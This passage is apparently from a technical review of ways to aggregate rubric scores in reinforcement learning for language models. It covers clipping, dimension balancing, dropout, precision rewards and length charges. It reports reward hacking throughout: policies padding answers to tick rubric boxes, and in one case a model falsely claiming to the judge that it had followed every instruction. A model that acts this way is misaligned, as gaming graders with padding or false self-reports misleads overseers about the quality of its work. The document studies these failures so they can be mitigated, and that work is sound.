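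GEAR still discards about a third of the deserved credit, so part of its advantage could come from giving dependent criteria less weight. One control suggests that the particular dependencies matter. With the Qwen model, the HealthBench score was 56.7 under the plain sum, 62.9 with the real graph and 55.8 with a randomly rewired graph. In another control, the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the criterion that depended on it and added up the verdicts as usual. This produced a little over half of GEAR's gain, so a developer can get much of the benefit by rewording the criteria.

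All three benchmarks score answers against criteria. The researchers also ran a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, and people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties. This comparison is closer to a test of overall quality, but it measured how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric. The researchers say it did not test expert views of factual correctness.

### Limiting the influence of one verdict

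Fan and colleagues studied another way for one criterion to outweigh others. A judge model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" for whether an answer meets a criterion, and the logarithm of their ratio serves as a confidence score. When these scores are added up, a criterion for which "yes" or "no" is far more probable affects the total more than one for which the two are almost equally probable, even if both criteria have the same weight.

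The obvious correction, rescaling every criterion so that meeting it adds the same amount on average, can make rankings less accurate because it also amplifies the noise in weak signals. When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale scores from a small judge model, Mistral-7B, in this way, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent.

Their own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead. It pools all the scores for the current group of answers, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. Any score *d* outside the range between the two medians, *c*₋ and *c*₊, moves to the nearer one:

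$$h = \min(c_+, \max(c_-, d))$$

No single criterion can then separate two answers by more than the distance between the medians. The table compares this mapping with others. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of groups in exactly the right order. The first uses the small judge on one dataset, and the second uses a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on answers to RubricHub questions. The last column gives WritingBench scores after training Mistral-7B with the larger judge, averaged over three seeds. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 before this training.

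| Mapping before addition | Small judge | Larger judge | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 75.3 | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 17.2 | |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6 | 36.1 | 48.5 |
| Wins over other answers | 66.0 | 38.8 | |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 77.2 | 42.1 | 52.2 |

The ranking test defines the correct order by the number of criteria met, so it measures only how well a mapping recovers the plain sum from a noisy judge. Clipping limits how much one criterion can contribute, but nine easy criteria can still each contribute up to that limit. When verdicts are accurate and decisive, clipping reproduces the weighted sum exactly, so B would still beat A.

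The training result is more substantial, because only the mapping differed between runs. But the gain is on another set of rubric scores, since WritingBench scores each answer on five criteria. Fan and colleagues also did not train a model on yes-or-no verdicts, the usual form of additive scoring, so the experiment doesn't show how much clipping would improve on training with those verdicts.

### Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation

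Conciseness can fall during training even when the rubric asks for it, because other criteria have more total weight. Xia and colleagues respond by making the dimensions of a rubric count equally. Their method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, first calculates the weighted share of criteria that answer *i* meets within each dimension *d*, written *r*. It then compares this share with those of the other answers in the group:

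$$A_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here, μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation on the dimension, and *D* is the number of dimensions the question's rubric covers. A final standardization puts the results on GRPO's usual scale.

Suppose a rubric has twelve criteria about content and three about style, all with equal weight. A padded answer meets eleven content criteria and no style criteria, and scores 11/15. A tidier answer meets eight and two, and scores 10/15. Across the group, content scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and style scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The padded answer is therefore 1.44 standard deviations above average on content and 2 below on style, while the tidier one is 0.22 below on content and 0.67 above on style. Averaging the two dimensions gives the padded answer −0.28 and the tidier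 one +0.22, which reverses their order.

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on chat, science and medical questions. They averaged the test scores over steps 400 to 600, when reward hacking usually appears. They also tested Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. The table shows scores for the better of its two settings.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Plain sum | Rubric Dropout | Fair-Race |
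|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Overall preference | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Correct answers | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| ResearchQA | Rubric coverage | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| HealthBench | Rubric coverage | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The gain over the plain sum was 5.05 points on Arena-Hard and 1.92 on HealthBench. The Arena-Hard gain is better evidence against box-ticking because that benchmark compares whole answers, so it doesn't reward covering a list. Neither does GPQA, which has known answers. Xia and colleagues link the smaller HealthBench gain to the medical rubrics already being more balanced. The ordinary rubric score rose at almost the same rate under both rules, so slower training does not explain the improvement.

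Answers were also shorter than under the plain sum, by 13 per cent at the end of training on the chat questions. But between steps 400 and 600 they grew by 37 per cent, about the same rate as under the sum. Balancing the dimensions seems to have reduced padding without stopping its growth.

The standardization is essential. When Xia and colleagues gave the dimensions equal weight without it, the Arena-Hard score was 2.65 points lower than with the plain sum. A dimension with only one criterion can score only 0 or 1, so it varies widely and dominates a simple average. But standardization can also magnify a judge's mistake. If seven of eight answers pass a dimension's only criterion, the eighth ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below average on that dimension, even if the judge was wrong to fail it.

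Equal weighting also discards the relative weights that the rubric's author gave the dimensions. A safety dimension with a critical criterion worth 5 points counts no more than communication style. This may be more suitable for a chatbot than for a triage service. Strong dimensions can still make up for weak ones, because the method averages the dimension scores.

Balancing also cannot restore a quality that the rubric leaves out, and each question's rubric covered only two to five dimensions. When Xia and colleagues trained on an existing reward model with no rubric, the Arena-Hard score reached 77.1, higher than with any rubric-only method. The comparison favors the reward model because it had learned to predict the kind of preference that Arena-Hard measures. Combining the balanced rubric with the part of the reward model's score that the rubric dimensions could not predict raised the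 Arena-Hard score to 79.6.

### Rubric Dropout

Rubric Dropout keeps the sum but changes which criteria enter it. At each training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues drop a random 30 to 50 per cent of a rubric's criteria and calculate the score from the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The indicator *m* is 1 for a criterion that is kept and 0 for one that is dropped. All answers in a group are scored on the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still reads the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra calls. A template that satisfies "well organized" on every prompt should earn reward less dependably if that criterion is often dropped.

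On average, dropout does not change what the sum rewards. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, before GRPO's rescaling, it multiplies every answer's expected advantage by the same factor and otherwise only adds noise. If each criterion for answers A and B has an independent one-in-two chance of staying, B's average lead shrinks from 1 point to half a point. B scores higher at half of the steps, A at about 45 per cent, and they tie at the rest. The training signal becomes less consistent, but it still favors B, which misses the critical criterion. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

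The benefit appears late in training. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B on questions and rubrics held out from training.

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

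Dropout raised the best score only slightly, if at all. It mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the score still fell by 16 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

Some rubrics state the same requirement several times. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has an independent one-in-two chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria as a block, which added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science at the 8-billion-parameter size.

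The gains came mostly from criteria about substance. With half the criteria dropped, the pass rate on science criteria that ask for a comparison rose from 41.9 to 55.9 per cent by step 600, while the pass rate on medical criteria about communication rose only from 35.4 to 35.9. Yang, Guo and colleagues measured only rubric scores, though they used a stronger judge and rubrics from other sources. The evidence on overall quality comes from Xia and colleagues' Arena-Hard comparison, where dropout gained 2.1 points.

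### Reweighting criteria during training

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, propose nearly the opposite treatment. In GRPO, a criterion that all or none of the answers in a group meet already has no effect. Their method, POW3R, also gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers. Evaluation still uses the original human weights.

This speeds up learning, but it may favor easy criteria. A criterion separates answers best when half of them meet it, as with the earlier reminder to drink fluids, and poorly when only 2 per cent do, as with the triage decision. In the earlier calculation, the same small training step was worth 0.25 for fluids and 0.098 for triage. POW3R's default settings can multiply a weight by between 0.67 and 1.5. If fluids got the highest multiplier and triage the lowest, the values would become 0.375 and 0.066,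 and the ratio between them would rise from about 2.6 to nearly 6.

*Focal Reward* (2026) adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. It multiplies each weight by 1 minus the criterion's saturation, an estimate of how far current answers already satisfy it. If saturation equaled the share of answers that meet the criterion, the values would be 0.125 for fluids and 0.096 for triage. The method works like a gradual cap because a criterion counts for less as more answers meet it.

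In their own tests, Tyagi and colleagues found that POW3R beat the plain sum in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. They measured the average rubric score and the share of answers that met every required criterion. The second measure helps detect compensation, because extra points elsewhere cannot make up for a missed requirement. Both measures, however, are rubric scores.

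Later results differ. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that POW3R scored 0.9 points higher than the sum on average. The paper's own method, which uses a technique from educational testing to estimate how difficult each criterion is, scored 1.7 points higher than the sum, and its typical answers were 11 to 48 per cent shorter. These gains, like the earlier results, are measured in rubric scores.

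Yang, Guo and colleagues, two of whom had co-authored POW3R, found that it did worse than leaving the weights unchanged. On the hard part of HealthBench, it averaged 27.0 late in training, against 28.2 for the plain sum. With POW3R, the training judge also gave more credit that the stronger judge rejected. The researchers suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. However, they tested a modified version in a single run. RubricHub doesn't label criteria by category, so the part of POW3R that balances categories had no effect, and they left out the smoothing that keeps its weights from changing abruptly.

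## Penalty items, length charges and precision terms

The methods in the previous section limit how much credit an answer can get from easy criteria. Apart from vetoes on a few named faults, they don't penalize material that matches no criterion, so a policy can add it without lowering its score. A developer can make such material lower the score by deducting points for faults or for length, or by rewarding an answer for the share of its text that is useful.

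Deductions need a list of faults, which is harder to write than a list of merits. An expert can list the half-dozen things a good reply to the bicarbonate question contains, but the possible faults have no such limit. The rubric for that question includes only one fault, which is giving the full dose without mentioning the risks.

Training also produces faults that rubric writers are unlikely to list. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on the plain sum that was asked whether allergies cause coughing. It answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then started again, eventually recommending the same three antihistamines four times. A model trained the same way on science questions solved a calculus problem correctly, added a verification step that contradicted the solution, and then called the verification mistaken.

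Even when a rubric penalizes a fault, the penalty may be too small. A 5-point penalty for irrelevant material won't deter padding that earns 8 points on other criteria.

A yes-or-no penalty also applies only once. After the first irrelevant paragraph, ten more don't lower the score any further, and any of them might meet a criterion. If every answer in a GRPO group incurs the penalty, subtracting the group's average score cancels it. When scores are clipped at 0, further faults have no effect on a score that penalties have already reduced to 0.

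Larger penalties can unfairly lower the scores of longer answers, which give a judge more to find fault with. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4's deductions pushed the scores of the excellent legal answers below those of the intermediate ones.

### General criteria and criteria that change

A single general criterion can cover many kinds of padding. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained a model on checklists written for each instruction. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer. They therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suit its context. They gave this requirement the maximum weight, 100.

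The judge rated each item from 0 to 100, so the deduction could grow with the amount of padding, unlike a yes-or-no penalty. The trained model improved on all five instruction-following and chat benchmarks. But the training did little to test the new requirement, because it used fixed pairs of answers that the starting model had written in advance. The policy could not keep generating new answers that might exploit the scoring and having them scored.

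*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Early versions inserted claims that they had followed every instruction, which misled the judge. The researchers added two checks to every rubric, one against "very verbose self-evaluation" and one requiring a complete last sentence. An answer that runs into the length limit will usually fail the second check.

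The reward is 1 if an answer passes every check in the rubric and 0 otherwise, so each new check works as a veto rather than a penalty item. The researchers report that these checks fully solved the problem in their experiments. They had also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with the experts from 0.515 to 0.728 out of 1, so a better judge probably contributed. The share of benchmark tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent.

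Other methods add new criteria during training, including two from 2025 that Ryu and colleagues describe. OnlineRubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues, compares the current policy's answers with a control model's at every step and adds criteria based on the differences. DR Tulu, by Shao, Asai and colleagues, keeps updating a rubric that draws on search results and includes criteria against bad behavior in the policy's recent answers. These methods can respond to faults that nobody predicted, but only after the policy has started to produce them.

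### Measuring precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues point out that rubric coverage is a form of recall, which in information retrieval means the share of the wanted material that a search finds. Researchers usually pair recall with precision, the share of the material found that is wanted. A search that returns every document has perfect recall but very poor precision. Ryu and colleagues' reward, FORK, combines the two so that a policy has to do well on both.

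To measure precision, the judge first splits an answer into sentences and discards greetings, headings and transitions. It then decides, for every criterion and every sentence, whether the sentence helps to address the criterion. Each criterion has one credit to give, and the sentences that address it share that credit equally. The total credit of sentence *i* is

$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

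Here *m* is 1 if sentence *i* helps to address criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *K* is the number of sentences that address criterion *j*. A criterion that no sentence addresses gives no credit. The judge sets a threshold for each answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches it. Repetition lowers a sentence's credit, because when two sentences address the same criterion, each gets half the credit for it.

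The judge separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct, and a single error makes the whole sentence incorrect. Precision, *P*, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with coverage, *R*, in a weighted harmonic mean called the F-beta score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β at 1, precision and coverage count equally. A higher β gives coverage more weight.

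Suppose a rubric for childhood fever has four equally weighted criteria: when to see a doctor, warning signs, fluids, and medicine doses. The table uses a threshold of 0.6 to compare three invented answers, none of which contains factual errors. The repetitive answer has one sentence on seeing a doctor, one on warning signs, two that both recommend fluids, and one saying that fevers are common. These sentences earn credits of 1, 1, ½, ½ and 0, so only the first two count as necessary. The tidy answer has one sentence on each of the first three topics. The padded answer adds a sentence on doses and eight sentences that address no criterion.

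| Answer | Sentences | Necessary | Precision | Coverage | FORK reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Tidy | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Padded | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The plain sum (the coverage column) ranks the padded answer first and ties the other two. FORK ranks the tidy answer first and the padded one last.

The harmonic mean limits how far coverage can make up for low precision. With β at 1 and a precision of 0.25, full coverage earns 0.40, whereas a simple average would give 0.63. A simple average also rewards giving up coverage for precision, since an answer consisting of one useful sentence has perfect precision and gets at least half marks. When Ryu and colleagues trained a policy on the simple average, coverage ended at 26.2 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent under the harmonic mean, while precision was about two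 points higher.

### FORK compared with penalties

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions with several rewards, using the same judge for each. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers to 1,391 held-out questions. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. Coverage and precision are also percentages, and length is in characters.

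| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Plain sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Sum with two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Sum with heavier absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Holistic preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
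| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

Every method that kept the sum produced answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's and lost about nine comparisons in ten. Adding two generic criteria hardly helped. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, without repetition or padding, and the other required every claim to be correct. Overall compliance with absence criteria was 40.4 per cent before training, 37.2 per cent after training on the plain sum, and 34.0 per cent with the two generic criteria added.

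This seems to conflict with the control in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where adding one criterion recovered nearly a third of the lost appropriateness. But that criterion was heavily weighted and closely matched the test. A general criterion may need a large weight to have any effect.

The win rate depends heavily on how the judge applies the two generic criteria. In another run, Ryu and colleagues had the judge decide directly whether each sentence was necessary and correct, then combined the resulting precision with coverage in the harmonic mean. This gave a win rate of 44.0 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent when necessity and correctness were single items in the sum. Replacing the direct question about necessity with shared credits raised the win rate to 68.0 per cent.

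Multiplying precision by length gives an estimate of how much of each answer was necessary and correct, though a rough one because precision counts sentences, not characters. The untrained model wrote about 1,100 characters of necessary and correct text per answer and 1,300 of other text. Training on the plain sum raised these to about 2,300 and 6,900. With FORK they were about 1,900 and 1,700, so most of the added text was necessary and correct.

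With β at 1, FORK's coverage was still 3.2 points lower than the plain sum's. Raising β to 1.25 removed that loss, with coverage at 35.8 per cent and precision at 49.0, and the answers were still less than half as long as under the plain sum. Raising it to 2 lowered precision further without increasing coverage. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated the FORK answers (β = 1) slightly more complete than the much longer ones from the plain sum (5.73 against 5.34).

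The holistic preference reward is simpler. The judge compares each new answer with one from the untrained model on coverage, necessity and correctness, and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training with this reward produced nearly the same win rate as FORK but raised coverage only about half as much. One possible reason is that once all the policy's answers beat the untrained model's, they all earn 1, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

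The trade-off between coverage and preference varies by field. On HealthBench, FORK's coverage was within a point of the plain sum's, and its win rate was 74.1 per cent, compared with 7.1 for the plain sum. Ryu and colleagues also trained models on science questions, with β set to 1.25 for FORK. On ResearchQA, where breadth matters more, FORK had lower coverage than the plain sum (58.9 per cent against 64.4) but a higher win rate (67.1 per cent against 16.1).

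### How much depends on the judge's instructions

Ryu and colleagues used two other runs to test whether lists of specific faults could do the same job. Both kept the harmonic mean but measured precision with criteria written for each question. One used criteria written before training, from comparisons between the untrained model and a model trained on the plain sum. The other used new criteria written at every step from the policy's current answers. The win rates were only 20.7 and 14.3 per cent, respectively.

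The win rates changed a lot when the researchers repeated the comparison with different instructions for the rubric-free judge, so the apparent advantage of checking every sentence over listing faults may depend on those instructions.

| Precision measure (β = 1) | Win rate, original instructions | Win rate, second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Faults listed before training | 20.7 | 88.6 |
| Faults listed at each step | 14.3 | 65.2 |
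| Direct question about each sentence | 44.0 | 84.6 |
| Shared credits (FORK) | 68.0 | 84.8 |

Under the second instructions, the list written before training did slightly better than FORK. In the original instructions, Mahmoud and colleagues told the judge to pay special attention to factual errors, and longer answers usually contain more of them. The difference between 20.7 and 88.6 per cent is too large to treat either figure as a plain measure of quality.

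Ryu and colleagues left the sum-based methods out of this check because their win rates were already so low, so the plain sum's win rate of 3.1 per cent might also have been much higher under the second instructions. The plain sum's low precision and repetitive answers are better evidence of a problem than its exact win rate.

### What counts as necessary

FORK counts a sentence as necessary if it helps to address a criterion, so a useful sentence about something the rubric omits counts as unnecessary. For example, an answer to the bicarbonate question might warn that the treatment can lower the patient's potassium, which the rubric doesn't mention. The warning doesn't change the score under the plain sum, but under FORK it lowers precision, exactly as an irrelevant sentence would. With a poor rubric, the reward could therefore teach a policy to leave out useful information.

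Ryu and colleagues tested the credits by deleting sentences, the ones marked unnecessary first, from 40 answers. Coverage hardly fell until 40 per cent of the sentences were gone, so the credits do identify text the rubric doesn't need. But the test can't show whether a reader would miss the deleted sentences, because it uses the same rubric.

The credits could also encourage box-ticking in dense sentences. A sentence that mentions three topics can earn a full credit for each, while each sentence of a careful three-sentence explanation earns only a third of a credit. The threshold can reduce this effect because the judge sets it separately for each answer, but the judges are weakest at this kind of decision. On a sample of 40 answers, the training judge's verdicts on necessity correlated at 0.534 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.703 for factual correctness and 0.719 for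 ordinary criteria.

Padding can also go undetected when it shares a sentence with something necessary. In a test of the version with direct questions, Ryu and colleagues split answers at line breaks instead of sentences, which tends to produce larger pieces. The average length of the trained policy's answers rose from 4,312 to 5,775 characters, and the win rate fell from 44.0 to 37.8 per cent. Splitting at line breaks still did much better than the plain sum under the same instructions.

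### Charging for each character

A length charge is much cheaper, because a computer can count characters without a judge. OpenAI uses one with HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. If *s* is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

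A 2,000-character answer keeps its score. A 6,000-character answer loses 0.0000294 × 4,000, or about 0.12, and a 1,000-character answer gains about 0.03. Unlike a yes-or-no penalty, the length charge grows with the answer's length.

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that longer answers may contain more valuable information but also have more chances to meet positive criteria. A developer could therefore raise a score through length alone, without making the model more useful or safer. On a 100-point scale, the length penalty for each additional 500 characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on the original HealthBench and 3.92 on its hard subset, but only 0.20 on the consensus criteria.

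The adjustment changes how OpenAI's own models compare on the original HealthBench.

| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score of the four and the lowest adjusted one. The same kind of adjustment reversed the result of the earlier comparison between additive and holistic training in a South Korean medical model. A model can also score higher with shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 before adjustment with answers averaging 3,228 characters, while GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with answers averaging 3,818.

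### Writing to the charge

OpenAI doesn't tell its models about the length charge in their prompts, but other developers can design a system around it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), who work for TietAI, describe in *MDIA* the company's medical system, which passes each question through several AI agents built on Google's Gemini models. One version's answers averaged 4,383 characters on HealthBench Professional. For a later version, they told the writing agent to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and the checking agent to trim the text to 3,000. The instructions were to cut filler and preambles but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs.

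The average length fell to 2,789 characters. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 out of 100, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 67.7 to 65.9. Both changes are smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about 2.3 points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco report for a single score.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gain under GPT-5.4 mainly to the smaller length charge. Removing 1,594 characters reduces the charge by about 4.7 points, yet the score rose by only 1.1. If nothing else changed, the shorter answers must have lost roughly three or four points of rubric credit (the exact figure depends on how many answers had already scored zero). Because slightly fewer answers scored zero, they conclude that the cap preserved the important clinical content. Given the lost credit, the cap seems to have removed some content the rubrics rewarded, though that content may not have been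 worth a clinician's time.

A length charge by itself does little to discourage superficial mentions. In a rubric with thirty equal criteria, each is worth about 0.033. At the HealthBench Professional rate, meeting one more criterion raises the adjusted score as long as it takes fewer than about 1,130 characters. The charge is less than 0.002 for a 60-character mention and about 0.018 for a 600-character explanation. If the judge gives both full credit, the mention therefore adds more to the adjusted score. Training on such a score could produce shorter answers that tick just as many boxes.

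The charge can also be too high for an answer that needs to be long. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that it treats references, caveats and warnings specific to a patient like filler. Both HealthBench tests use the same 2,000-character baseline, although GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the clinicians' tasks were nearly twice as long as its answers on the original benchmark. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest leaving references and supplementary material out of the count, and asking clinicians to judge how quality changes with length.
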